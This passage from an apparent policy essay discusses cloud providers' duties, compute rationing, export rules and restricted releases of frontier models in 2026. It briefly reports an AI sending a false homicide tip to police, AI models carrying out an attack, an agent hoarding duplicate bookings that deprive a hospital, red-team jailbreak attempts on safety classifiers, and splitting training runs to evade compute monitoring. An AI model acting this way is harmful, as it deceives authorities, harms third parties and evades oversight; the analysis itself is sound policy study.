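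The extra bookings cost the start-up nothing, so a loyal agent would make them. On average, 2.1 providers will have a batch of 1,000 chips ready and the start-up will use 0.973 of a batch, leaving about 1,127 chips unused. If the providers need a day to find other customers, roughly 27,000 chip-hours are lost. A hospital laboratory that wanted chips on Monday may have been told there were none.

Warner's draft would not cover cloud services sold only to businesses, but its standards illustrate the conflict. The agent followed its user's directions and caused its user no harm. If it had booked only one batch to spare the laboratory, it would have worsened the start-up's chances and might have breached its duty to the start-up. The draft leaves harm to businesses and government to a working group of federal agencies, which would study fraud, misuse and genuine mistakes. The bookings involved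 no fraud or mistake, and it is debatable whether they were misuse.

The law already limits what a fiduciary may do for a client. A lawyer may not help a client commit fraud. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the Supreme Court of California held that a therapist whose patient seriously threatens someone must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim, even if this means breaking a confidence. The victim in that case was identifiable, but the agent has no information about the laboratory.

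A general duty to care for the public would help little, because the agent would have to guess whether the laboratory's work mattered more than the start-up's, and its user could no longer rely on it. A legislature could instead ban duplicate bookings for the same job. The agent could then do its best for the start-up within a limit that also bound competitors' agents, much as directors pursue profit within the law. The start-up would lose 27 percentage points of certainty. A non-refundable deposit would prevent fewer duplicates than a ban, but it would be easier to enforce, because no cloud provider can see what the agent has booked elsewhere.

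## Cloud providers: duties to check customers and to share capacity

The start-up's agent could book the same job three times because each cloud provider saw only its own orders. Within its own data centres, though, a provider knows who uses its chips, and in a shortage it decides who gets them. Some reformers therefore want providers to check their customers and turn some away, while others want them to serve everyone on fair terms. A provider could not do both without rules on when it may refuse.

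### What a provider can see and do

Banks must watch for money laundering, and airlines must check who boards their planes. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, propose that compute providers do similar work for governments that regulate frontier models. They describe four roles:

- securing systems, so that nobody steals model weights or shuts down a service many people rely on;
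- keeping records of who rents compute and how much they use;
- verifying customers' identities and checking that they run the kind of work they declared;
- enforcing rules by limiting or cutting off customers who break them.

Providers already do much of this. Their guards and firewalls protect careful customers against most opportunistic thieves, though almost certainly not against hackers working for a state. They keep usage records for billing and can close accounts. They cannot yet block a particular model, because they normally don't know which model a customer is running.

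Verification depends on what a provider can learn without reading a customer's code or data. The provider knows how many chips the customer rents, for how long, and how they are connected. It can also measure power use and the traffic between machines. A large training run keeps tens of thousands of chips busy at a steady rate, with heavy traffic between them and little to the internet. This pattern is usually enough to tell training from other work.

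The provider can also estimate how much computing a customer has done by multiplying the number of chips by their peak speed, the time they ran and the share of peak speed they achieved. Suppose a customer rents 20,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second, for 100 days. If the chips average 40% of peak speed, they perform about 6.9 × 10²⁵ operations. A provider that knows only the rental period must allow for 100%, which gives 1.7 × 10²⁶ operations. A legal threshold of 10²⁶ operations would fall between the two figures, so the provider would need measurements from the chips to tell whether the customer had crossed it.

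Software that identifies AI workloads is likely to make mistakes in practice. Heim and colleagues cite research in which it was 95% accurate, but they warn that conditions in commercial data centres are messier than in laboratory tests and that a 5% error rate may be too high. Suppose the law covers 10 of a provider's 1,000 large jobs, all of them training runs, and the software classifies both covered and uncovered jobs with 95% accuracy. It would flag 9 or 10 of the covered runs and about 50 jobs that the law does not cover. Because most flags would be wrong, a flag would justify questioning the customer but not cutting off its service.

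A customer could also try to hide a run by splitting it among several providers, much as money launderers split deposits. Heim and colleagues reply that each new generation of models has needed about ten times as much compute as the last. If the threshold sits just above today's models, a developer would need more than ten large providers to keep each part below it, and few providers have that much capacity. To catch smaller evasions, providers would have to share information about customers, which could raise competition concerns.

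The larger gap is that some developers own their compute. Google, Meta and SpaceXAI train mostly on their own or their parent's chips, so the provider would be checking its own company. Heim and colleagues would apply the same duties to internal use. They accept that such a company has a strong incentive to file false reports, and they suggest outside inspections and whistleblower protections. Even when a developer rents compute, the provider's independence can be limited, since Amazon and Google each own a large stake in Anthropic.

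### From Executive Order 14110 to the 2026 export rule

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed in October 2023, started to put the record-keeping role into law. It required companies to report very large computing clusters. It also directed the Commerce Department to make cloud providers report any foreign customer that trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations.

The U.S. Department of Commerce (2024) proposed the detailed rules that January. They would have required cloud providers and their foreign resellers to run customer identification programmes. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security explained that these programmes would gather the kind of "Know Your Customer" information that other industries already collect.

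President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, but the identity checks also rested on Executive Order 13984, which he had signed in January 2021 and did not revoke. The Commerce Department could therefore still finish that part of the rule, though it is not known to have done so. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI policies based on a March 2025 copy, lists the rule as a proposal.

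Export controls now impose the main duty to check customers. An interim rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restricts remote access to advanced American chips by companies that are based, or have a parent company, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. A supplier needs a licence to send chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows the centre will give such a company access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", the government's measure of chip power. That equals about 750 Nvidia H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

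Suppliers must ask whether a foreign data centre's customers fall into the restricted group. If its operator refuses to answer, the law presumes the supplier knows of a forbidden use, as Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) adds that operators may need to learn about their customers' customers. Operators that already serve restricted companies above the threshold have 90 days to obtain a licence, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026).

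The rule gives providers a strong reason to verify identities, but only for a narrow purpose, and it does not cover an American developer training a dangerous model in Texas. It is also open to legal challenge. The Bureau of Industry and Security had previously advised that export rules did not cover providing computing capacity as a service, and it had asked Congress to pass a Remote Access Security Act, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). A company could argue that the bureau asked for a new law because it lacked the power to impose the rule. The public can comment until 18 January 2027, but the rule binds companies in the meantime.

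### Common carriage and utility regulation

A common carrier is a business that must serve anyone who asks, on reasonable and non-discriminatory terms. The idea began with trades that travellers had to rely on, such as ferries and inns. A ferryman could refuse a passenger if the boat was full or the cargo dangerous, but not because a rival had paid him to. Public utility regulation usually goes further. A commission approves an electricity company's prices and makes it plan for enough capacity to serve its area. In return, the company often gets a protected territory and a chance to earn a fair profit.

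*Why The Cloud Should Be a Public Utility* (Nie, Skeadas and colleagues, 2025) proposes that state utility commissions regulate cloud providers and require transparent prices, equal treatment of customers and systems that work together. The paper compares the cloud to nineteenth-century railways, which gave Standard Oil secret rebates of up to 50% while farmers paid full price. Cloud providers likewise offer large customers discounts and have partnered with AI developers on mostly secret terms.

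Nie and colleagues make a good case that compute would be easier to regulate than a search engine or social network. States that tried to treat those services as common carriers ran into legal difficulties, partly because the services tailor what each user sees. But an hour on a given chip is much the same for everyone, and providers already meter it.

The comparison with railways is weaker on market power. A farmer often had only one railway within reach, whereas a company can rent chips in another state or from a smaller provider. The market is concentrated enough to justify scrutiny, but not every provider has captive customers. A fair rule on equal treatment would allow discounts that reflect real savings, since a customer who rents 10,000 chips for three years costs less to serve, per chip, than one who rents eight for a weekend.

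Common carriage conflicts most directly with customer checks when a provider objects to what a customer does. Amazon suspended the social network Parler from its cloud in January 2021, after the attack on the US Capitol, because it found Parler unable to remove content that encouraged violence. Nie and colleagues count this suspension among the decisions private companies should not make alone. Heim and colleagues would instead encourage providers to write safety conditions into their terms of service and enforce them.

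A statute could reconcile the two duties by listing the grounds for refusal. A provider would have to accept any customer who could pay and would comply with the law. It could refuse a customer who failed an identity check or lacked a required licence, and suspend a job that was causing serious harm. A customer who was refused or suspended would get reasons and a quick appeal. Under such a statute, Amazon could have suspended Parler only on a listed ground. The provider would lose some freedom to act on its own judgment, including when that judgment was right and the law was out of date.

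### Separating the cloud from model development

A provider that also develops models has a reason to treat rivals badly. In a shortage, every chip that Google rents to Anthropic is one that Google's own researchers cannot use. Heim and colleagues note that many industries restrict how the owner of a platform may compete on it, and suggest that the cloud market may need similar rules. Congress set an early example in 1906, when it barred railways from carrying most goods they produced themselves, so that a railway with its own coal mine could not squeeze out other mines.

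Applied strictly, this rule would force Google to sell either its cloud business or its AI laboratory. The sale would remove the conflict of interest and make the provider a more credible inspector of developers. But Google designs chips and models together, so a split could slow work on both. A weaker version would let Google keep both but require its laboratory to order chips on the same published terms as outsiders, and an auditor would check that the laboratory waited in the same queue.

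The evidence that owners refuse to rent computing capacity to rivals is mixed. Meta declined Anthropic's request for capacity, while SpaceX rented it a whole data centre. A high enough price can persuade an owner to rent to a rival, but an owner that needs the chips itself may refuse at any price. Separating cloud provision from AI development also becomes harder as the two businesses merge, since Anthropic and SpaceX are now among the ten largest cloud companies. A statute would need to cover developers that rent out spare capacity, perhaps only those above a minimum size, to avoid discouraging developers from offering it.

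### Priority orders and the GAIN AI Act

Neither common carriage nor separation requires a cloud provider to serve a hospital before an advertiser. The Defense Production Act of 1950 does let the US president require a company to fill orders that serve the national defence before any others. Dodge (2024), in *Creating a Public Cloud through the Defense Production Act*, argues that the government could use the Act to obtain chips for a public cloud.

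According to Dodge, the president would first have to find that the chips are scarce and essential to national defence, and that the government could not otherwise meet its needs without severely disrupting the civilian market. The Act defines national defence broadly enough to include critical infrastructure, and the Biden administration used the Act in 2022 to address a shortage of baby formula. Another part of the Act lets the government buy or finance essential goods. Purchases above $50 million normally need approval from Congress, but presidents often waive the restrictions.

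Dodge's reading is plausible for a cloud that serves defence or protects infrastructure, but strained for one that mostly serves university research, since a court might ask how that research promotes the national defence. A priority order also shifts the shortage to other buyers, and Dodge quotes a warning that such orders could displace a manufacturer of lifesaving medical equipment. Most of the Act's powers lapse unless Congress keeps renewing them, and the renewal in force when Dodge wrote ran only to September 2025.

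Congress considered a different kind of priority in 2025. The *GAIN AI Act of 2025*, which Senator Jim Banks and five colleagues from both parties introduced in the US Senate on 6 November, would have put American buyers of advanced chips ahead of buyers in China and other "countries of concern". A company that wanted a licence to sell there would have to certify three things:

1. It had publicly offered the chips to Americans, given them at least 15 business days to respond, and preferred any who then took real steps to buy within another 15.
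2. It had no backlog of American orders and could not foresee one over the next 12 months.
3. It was not giving foreign buyers better prices or terms.

The bill covered chip sales, so it would not have helped anyone who wanted to rent computing time. It also expressly barred federal officials from choosing among American buyers. If Amazon and a university had both asked for the same chips, the seller could have supplied Amazon. The bill would have enlarged the American share of chips without changing how Americans divided it, and the largest buyers were best placed to take advantage of the increase.

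An earlier version had passed the Senate on 9 October as part of the annual defence bill, according to Baker Botts' *“America First” for AI Chips*. The House's defence bill lacked the provision, and lawmakers left it out of the final bill in December. Nvidia and the White House had opposed it, according to Transport Topics' *Nvidia’s Lobbying Pays Off in AI Export Fight*. The separate Senate bill went to committee the day it was introduced, and a March 2026 copy of BillTrack50's *GAIN AI Act of 2025* shows no later action. By July 2026, lawmakers who wanted tighter controls were promoting three other chip bills, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), an article on Senator Jim Banks' website.

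Supporters such as Brad Carson, in Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Senate NDAA Includes US First AI Chip Sales Provision*, argued that when chips are scarce, every chip sold abroad is one that Americans cannot use. CSIS's *The GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness* objected that the bill also covered older chips made for foreign markets. Carson's argument holds only if the same factory capacity could make chips that Americans want. The bill partly addressed this by covering backlogs for comparable chips that use the same production capacity, but a public offer of an outdated chip would help few American developers.

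### Three ways to divide a shortage

Suppose a provider has 1,000 units of capacity for the next month and four customers who want 1,500 between them. An AI developer wants 800 and would pay up to $10 a unit. An advertising company wants 200 at up to $9, a start-up wants 300 at up to $7, and a hospital research group wants 200 at up to $4.

The provider could sell to the highest bidders. It could treat the customers equally, by filling the same proportion of each request or by giving each customer an equal amount, up to what it asked for. Or it could serve the hospital first, as a public priority, and sell the rest to the highest bidders.

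| Customer | Request | By price | Equal proportions | Equal amounts | Public priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI developer | 800 | 800 | 534 | 300 | 800 |
| Advertising company | 200 | 200 | 133 | 200 | 0 |
| Start-up | 300 | 0 | 200 | 300 | 0 |
| Hospital | 200 | 0 | 133 | 200 | 200 |
| Total value at what customers would pay | | $9,800 | $8,469 | $7,700 | $8,800 |

Selling by price gives the highest total value, but that total measures budgets as well as usefulness. The hospital may have bid low only because patients don't pay for the computing its research uses. Common carriage would also allow this result. If the provider charges everyone $7, the highest losing bid, it discriminates against nobody, but the hospital still gets no capacity. To help customers with little money, equal treatment has to mean more than equal prices.

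Cutting every request by the same proportion gives each customer some capacity, but not always enough to be useful. If the developer's training run needs 800 connected units, 534 may be useless to it. The method also rewards exaggeration. If the developer asks for 1,200 units instead of 800, its share rises to 632 and the hospital's falls to 105. The other customers would soon learn to exaggerate too.

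Giving each customer an equal amount removes the reason to exaggerate requests but creates a reason to use false names. If the developer splits its request between two accounts that each ask for 400 units, it receives 400 units instead of 300, and the start-up's share drops from 300 to 200. A provider therefore needs to know who its customers are to ration by customer, even though checking customers can conflict with serving them equally.

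Public priority loses less total value here than either form of equal treatment, because it moves only 200 units. If the remaining units sell at the highest failed bid, the developer pays $9 each instead of $7. The provider collects $7,200 from the developer and $800 from the hospital, for a total of $8,000, compared with $7,000 under the first method. The developer and the advertising company therefore bear the cost of the hospital's priority. With other bids, or a legal limit on prices, the provider could lose money instead.

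Someone must still decide who deserves priority. During the gas shortages of the 1970s, the Federal Power Commission ranked customers by use, with homes near the top and large industrial boilers at the bottom. Compute is harder to rank because one cluster can do many kinds of work, and a customer can describe almost any of them as research. An official who ranked individual projects could also favour friends, as the dispute over ABC's licences suggests. A fixed reserve for a few defined groups, such as public hospitals and universities, would reduce the opportunity for favouritism. The statute should also forbid these groups to resell their computing time, since a hospital could otherwise buy it at $4 and sell it at $9.

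### Investment, privacy, secrets and relocation

Companies that expect a regulator to hold down prices may build less, which would prolong the shortage. In the example, a limit of $5 would cut the provider's revenue from $7,000 to $5,000 when high prices give it the best reason to expand. Brookings' *Why the GAIN AI Act would undermine US AI preeminence* (2025) similarly warned that the bill would stop American chipmakers from getting fair market prices. Utility law addresses this problem by guaranteeing a reasonable return, but a guarantee here would encourage overbuilding in a market where many expect the boom to end. Reserving a small share of capacity and leaving the rest at market prices would do less harm to investment. The rule could also exempt small providers, because the largest companies can bear compliance costs more easily, which could help them squeeze out the rest.

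The privacy objection applied most strongly to the 2024 identification proposal, which covered foreign customers of every size. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, pointed out in *Department of Commerce “Know Your AI Customer Rule” Must Protect Privacy* that providers would have had to ask Americans for proof that they were not foreign, and would have kept foreigners' names, payment details and access times for long periods. The group argued that the Stored Communications Act, a federal privacy law, forbids providers from giving the government some of this information without a subpoena or other legal process.

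Heim and colleagues avoid much of this problem by covering only customers who use enough compute for frontier work. These are mostly large companies, which have weaker privacy claims than individuals. The provider would keep its records and report only above a legal threshold, on reasonable suspicion or in answer to a lawful demand. This answers the concern well for a student renting one chip, but is less reassuring for a foreign company, which may not trust the American government to limit its demands. Heim and colleagues acknowledge that governments would have strong incentives to misuse their access.

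Developers also have secrets to protect from their providers. If Google saw power use jump on thousands of chips rented to Anthropic and stay high for three months, it could guess, without reading Anthropic's code, that a new model was coming. A duty to keep and analyse such records would give Google more reason to look.

Staff who monitor cloud customers could work apart from Google's own AI laboratory and be forbidden to share what they learn, and an outside auditor could check that these rules are followed. Some newer chips also contain a protected area that might let a customer prove, for example, that it had run a required safety test without revealing anything else. Heim and colleagues cautioned in 2024 that nobody had fully tested this use under commercial conditions. Publishing the price of a large contract can also reveal a developer's plans. The GAIN AI Act protected customers'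 names, contract terms and prices from public disclosure. A cloud regulator could publish standard rates and examine individual contracts in confidence.

Finally, customers and providers might move to places with weaker rules, because a training run is easier to move abroad than a factory. Heim and colleagues suggest that the United States and its allies could supply the best chips only to countries that adopt similar checks. The November 2026 rule already applies to American chips abroad, which makes relocation less useful to the Chinese companies it targets. That method would not help a single state that wanted to require equal service or a hospital reserve, so those duties would work better in federal law or as a condition of tax relief.

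### Which duties are fiduciary

Most of these duties are ordinary regulation. A provider that checks identities acts for the government, perhaps against the customer's wishes. A common carrier must treat its customers fairly but may bargain with them and keep the profit. A company that fills a priority order obeys the president and need not put anyone's interests ahead of its own. The rule against owning both a cloud and an AI laboratory resembles a trustee's duty to avoid conflicts of interest, but a company could comply by selling one business and would still owe the public no loyalty.

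Security comes closest to a fiduciary duty. When Anthropic runs a model on Amazon's machines, it entrusts its weights to Amazon and cannot easily watch what Amazon does. A public claim on privately bought chips involves no such entrustment. A legislature could reasonably require Amazon to protect the weights with care and never use a tenant's secrets for its own benefit. The second requirement would be a true duty of loyalty, limited to the information and files entrusted. Without such a law, two large companies that negotiated a detailed contract would usually have to rely on its terms.

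Even the duty to keep a tenant's model weights safe would be owed only to the tenant. Amazon could protect Anthropic's weights and still refuse every university that asked for chips. The public might benefit if the weights were kept from criminals, but it could not sue if Amazon was careless. A duty to report dangerous customers would further limit Amazon's loyalty to its tenants, much as a therapist must sometimes break a patient's confidence to protect someone else. The statute should state this limit explicitly, so that a tenant could not bring a claim against a provider for making a lawful report.

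### Publicly owned compute

A government that owns chips can give the hospital priority without imposing a duty on a private company, which also avoids most arguments about taking private property. Dodge cites the law professors Ganesh Sitaraman and Tejas Narechania, who argue that a public cloud would increase competition as well as support research. The agency running the cloud would still need allocation rules and an appeal process, because a public owner can also show favouritism.

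The main difficulty is scale. Dodge proposes paying for the first chips from the Defense Production Act's fund, which could hold no more than $750 million, excluding the current year's appropriation. At an assumed $30,000 each, that would buy 25,000 H100s, about 1.4% of what OpenAI was using at the end of 2025, and leave nothing for buildings or electricity. A cluster that size could support a lot of academic work, but it could not train many frontier models. The government would also have to replace the chips every few years, which is why the strategic semiconductor reserve that Dodge mentions would suit basic components better than AI chips.

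A government could instead rent computing time and give it to the groups it wants to help. In the example, it would have to outbid the advertising company and pay $9 for each of the hospital's 200 units. If the hospital contributed $4 a unit, the subsidy would be $1,000. Taxpayers would bear a cost that a legal priority leaves to other customers. Legislators could see that cost in the budget and decide whether the research was worth it. But renting wouldn't work if every provider were full or refused to sell, and the subsidy would rise with the price of compute.

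## Who gets access to the most capable models: the restricted releases of 2026

A hospital that obtains enough computing time may still lack access to the best model. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI limited their strongest cyber and biology capabilities to organisations they chose. The law mostly leaves such choices to the developer.

### Claude Mythos and Claude Fable

In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave a limited group of cyber defenders and providers of critical software access to Claude Mythos Preview, a new model that the company did not plan to offer to everyone. A draft blog post that Anthropic had accidentally made public in March called the model "currently far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities", according to Fortune (2026).

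Anthropic set the security criteria for joining. Tolomia (2026) reported in *Anthropic is expanding its restricted cybersecurity AI program to roughly 200 partners* that the programme started with about 50 organisations and was expanding to about 200 by the summer. Anthropic said that members had already found more than 10,000 high or critical security flaws. In *Expanding Project Glasswing*, it gave priority for later rounds to essential infrastructure providers, maintainers of critical open-source software and safety testers. It also said that a general release would need safeguards strong and precise enough to stop misuse, and that, to its knowledge, no developer had yet built them.

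On 9 June Anthropic released one model under two names, Claude Fable 5 for the general public and Claude Mythos 5 for Glasswing members. The price is the same, but Fable 5 has extra classifiers, separate AI systems that check requests for signs of misuse. When they detect a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead and the user is told. The classifiers also check for distillation, which is training a rival model on Claude's answers.

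Anthropic admitted that it had made these safeguards strong but less precise so that it could release the model sooner. They affected less than 5% of sessions on average, but they could affect a much larger share of one group's sessions. If biologists accounted for 2% of all sessions and Opus 4.8 took over in 90% of theirs, only 1.8% of all sessions would be affected, yet biologists would rarely get the better model for their work.

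The US government soon began to control access too. That summer Anthropic suspended both models because of American export controls, and it later restored Mythos 5 to some US organisations with the government's approval. ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, had been invited to join Glasswing but then learned that it could not have access. Some other participants kept Mythos Preview, though the exact criteria were unclear, according to Techzine's *Small group of users retains access to Mythos*.

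In October Anthropic opened Mythos to a wider range of applicants. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes three tiers of access: Defense, Red Team and Specialized Access. Individuals can apply only for Defense. An organisation must prove its identity, describe its security work and confirm that it has the required security controls. Anthropic aims to reply within seven business days. It reviews every application for Specialized Access in depth with the US government.

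Anthropic may refuse access to organisations that do little defensive work or whose identity it cannot confirm. It also considers whether someone could divert the capabilities or force the organisation to hand over access, and it is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. These grounds are sensible but broad, and Anthropic can later narrow or withdraw access. The programme's page does not promise to explain individual decisions or mention a way to appeal them.

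Anthropic has kept the two-name arrangement for later versions. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% on a test of scientific research and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%, so the public loses very little outside the restricted areas. Biologists can now apply for fuller access through a separate verification programme.

### OpenAI's cyber models

OpenAI also restricted a model called GPT-5.4-Cyber to verified defenders on 30 April, according to the security newsletter AppSecSanta (2026). The newsletter quotes a TechCrunch headline about OpenAI's earlier criticism of Anthropic for limiting Mythos. By June, OpenAI was giving unrestricted access to its cyber-capable models only to vetted security researchers, government partners and corporate partners, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

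OpenAI also limits the cyber functions of GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model. Anthropic's comparison table for Mythos 5.2 lists Astra for OpenAI in most tests but GPT-6 Cyber in a cybersecurity test, which suggests that OpenAI treats them as separate models.

OpenAI decides who counts as a vetted researcher or a corporate partner, and neither label gives anyone a right to access. The OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt a dangerous release, but that power does not help a researcher whom OpenAI has wrongly refused.

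### How Cursor lost and regained access

OpenAI's dispute with Cursor had much less to do with dangerous capabilities. Cursor is a coding tool that lets programmers choose between models from several developers. In August 2026 SpaceX, which owns the rival developer xAI, completed its $60 billion purchase of the company that makes Cursor. On 28 August OpenAI announced that it would stop supplying Cursor on 12 November and would not provide future models, including Astra, before then.

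OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) said OpenAI could not be confident that SpaceX would obey its terms of service. It said that after Elon Musk bought Twitter, Twitter broke a contract with OpenAI, and that Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms. OpenAI's contract with Cursor allowed it to cancel within a limited period after a change of owner, and OpenAI gave the longest notice the contract provided for.

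The cyber restrictions depend on what a user wants to do and whether the developer can verify the user. OpenAI, however, dropped Cursor because of who had bought it. Programmers who had broken no rule would have lost access through Cursor, though they could presumably have gone to OpenAI directly. OpenAI also gave a safety reason, its responsibility for how people would use Astra. But it was refusing to supply a competitor, and its chief executive had recently fought Musk in court.

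Cursor's users had little legal protection. The Next Web's *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* (2026) pointed out that Europe's cloud switching rules protect customers who leave a provider, but not customers whom a provider drops. A common carrier would have needed a better reason than a change of owner to drop Cursor, although repeated breaches of contract might have been enough.

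OpenAI extended Cursor's access on the day of the deadline, and on 2 December it announced a new agreement with SpaceX. Cursor, by then renamed Grok Build, would keep OpenAI's models and gain Astra, according to Reuters' *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026). The agreement includes stronger protections on how SpaceX may use the models and their outputs.

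OpenAI has not explained why it changed its mind or what those protections are. Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* repeats TechCrunch's speculation that OpenAI may have wanted the revenue before its stock market listing, and that SpaceX may have hoped to rent data centre capacity to OpenAI. SpaceX had bargaining power that a small security firm turned away by Anthropic or OpenAI usually lacks.

### The case for restriction and the open-weights letter

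The main argument for restricting access is that attackers and defenders can use the same skill. In Anthropic's tests, Mythos took 31 minutes to write an exploit (a program that takes advantage of a flaw) for a known weakness in the core of Windows. A company that gets the model first can look for such weaknesses in its own software and fix them. If everyone gets it on the same day, attackers can start before the fixes are ready.

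Restriction also gives a developer time to test its safeguards. Anthropic paid outsiders to attack Fable 5's classifiers, and in more than 1,000 hours they found no universal jailbreak, a method that reliably gets round the safeguards on many kinds of request. But the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short test. Anthropic concedes that it probably cannot prevent all universal jailbreaks and hopes to make them slow and expensive enough to catch attackers before they do much harm.

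The best-known case for openness is Microsoft's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), published on 24 July. Developers of open-weight models publish the weights, so anyone can download, run and modify the models. The letter compares these models to open-source software, which now supports most of the internet and many US military systems, and argues that they spread opportunity and strengthen competition. It acknowledges that the unlawful copying of closed models is a problem, but calls for targeted rules instead of broad limits on techniques that developers also use legitimately.

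The letter had 235 signatories by early August, including Nvidia, Amazon and OpenAI, according to *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026). Willison reads it as an attempt to stop the US government from restricting open models on safety grounds. Many of the signatories also had a commercial interest in open models, since companies that run them still buy chips from Nvidia or rent them from Amazon and Microsoft. In late July Anthropic, which sells closed models, was the only major AI company that had not signed, according to Foundation Capital's *The U.S. should build open models, not ban them*.

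The letter's main point on safety is that "relying solely on closed models is not inherently safe", because people can break into them or misuse them. The summer's attack on Hugging Face supports this, since the OpenAI models that carried it out were closed and OpenAI was running them at the time. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) similarly argues that open models are not inherently less secure.

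However, a closed model is easier to fix after a mistake. Anthropic could withdraw Mythos 5 from its users within days, but a developer that has published its weights cannot recall the copies. Opponents of open release also fear that a model's safeguards "evaporate once the weights are public", as Just Security puts it, because users can retrain the model for purposes its developer never intended. For a model that can find and exploit serious flaws on its own, this is a strong reason not to publish the weights immediately.

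But the power to withdraw a model also leaves its users dependent on the developer and the developer's government. ENISA lost its place in Glasswing, and programmers who used Cursor spent three months expecting to lose OpenAI's models. Neither could have happened if they had held the weights on their own machines. Open models therefore help protect users from arbitrary refusal, even if they are somewhat weaker than the best closed ones. The letter does not give anyone a claim to a closed model.

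### The White House accord

On 29 September President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Each agreed to four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor what its models can do and stop them from hacking into systems;
- an internal team that checks those controls and makes sure problems are fixed;
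- an independent external auditor or evaluator;
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports.

None of these layers covers access. A company could comply fully and still refuse every university that applied for its best model, or admit only its business partners. The heads of Microsoft and the founder of Amazon attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. The accord therefore leaves out the two largest cloud providers.

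Business Standard's *US AI accord* explains that the accord does not create a common government-appointed auditor or set a single testing method. Two companies could therefore hire auditors who apply different tests, and both could announce that they had passed.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that it has no formal enforcement mechanism. The accord says only that it may make sense to turn the commitments into law as the technology develops. Existing law still applies. The FTC, which is investigating several AI companies for possible unfair or deceptive practices, might treat a false claim of compliance as deceptive.

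The companies agreed at a meeting with administration officials on 3 December to hire auditors by 31 December and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The auditors could therefore start work a month before there are minimum standards to check against. The companies "will aim" to have a board committee review their compliance by the end of January.

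In October, *AI takes on great experiment in self-rule* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) said that the leading developers were creating a national structure to govern themselves. It described companies working on different versions of the idea rather than a single organisation with members, rules and penalties. The closest thing to such an organisation so far is the signatories' promise to meet regularly and set standards.

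Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) warns that those meetings may raise antitrust concerns, and plaintiffs have already sued AI companies over alleged coordination to slow development. A joint decision to refuse certain customers would be even harder to defend, because competitors who agree not to deal with someone can break antitrust law. A self-governing body that handled access would probably need legislation to protect it.

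The government has meanwhile begun to take a firmer tone. In October, Trump created a Super Intelligence Force of senior officials to coordinate federal policy. After Anthropic disclosed that its AI had sent a false homicide tip to the Philadelphia police, the force declared that companies must report security incidents and repair the harm, calling this "not optional". But a task force's statement doesn't create a penalty, so the government could punish a company that ignored it only if the company had also broken some law.

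### What a trustee would have done differently

If a statute had required Anthropic and OpenAI to hold their restricted capabilities as trustees for the public, the duty of impartiality would not have forced them to give everyone access. In *Re Hay's Settlement Trusts* (1981), an English court held that trustees who could give money to almost anyone in the world did not have to list every candidate, but did have to consider the range of possible recipients and whether each gift was appropriate.

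Under that standard, Anthropic could still have started Glasswing with 50 organisations. It would have had to look beyond the companies it already knew and consider, for example, whether small hospitals needed help more than large banks did. It would probably have had to publish its criteria and accept applications for Mythos earlier than October. If an applicant was a shareholder or supplier, such as Amazon or Google, someone without a stake in the relationship should have made the decision.

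ENISA's case is different because a trustee must obey the law, so a duty of impartiality could not have allowed Anthropic to ignore an export order. The duty could still have required the company to tell ENISA whether the order was the reason for the agency's exclusion, apply for permission on the agency's behalf, and restore the invitation if the government agreed.

A duty of care would have changed less, because Anthropic already checks identities, requires security controls and keeps most users' data for 30 days to detect misuse. But the duty also covers people whom safeguards wrongly block, so a trustee would need to measure how often that happens to biologists and other groups, not just to the average user. A trustee may not use its powers for its own benefit, so the filter against distillation deserves the closest scrutiny. Anthropic says the filter keeps dangerous capabilities out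 of models built without safeguards, but it also protects Anthropic from competitors.

Under English trust law, trustees generally do not have to disclose why they exercised a discretion in a particular way, as the Court of Appeal held in *Re Londonderry's Settlement* (1964). Administrative law is a better model for giving reasons, because US federal agencies must normally state their grounds briefly when they deny a written application. Anthropic could do the same for applicants it refuses, leaving out details that would help an impostor try again. Applicants would then know what to dispute, which would make a right of appeal to someone outside the company worth having.

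OpenAI gave fairly specific reasons for dropping Cursor, but its conflict of interest was the larger problem. A trustee competing with SpaceX would have had to let an independent person decide whether the past breaches justified a cut-off. That person could have asked for stricter terms first, with suspension if SpaceX broke them. The December agreement suggests that acceptable terms existed, though SpaceX might not have accepted them in August.

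### Protecting the public while sharing the benefits

A trustee owes the public both a duty to prevent misuse and a duty to share benefits, so it cannot settle a conflict between them by asking whom to serve. How to settle it depends largely on how well the developer can tell honest applicants for access from dangerous ones.

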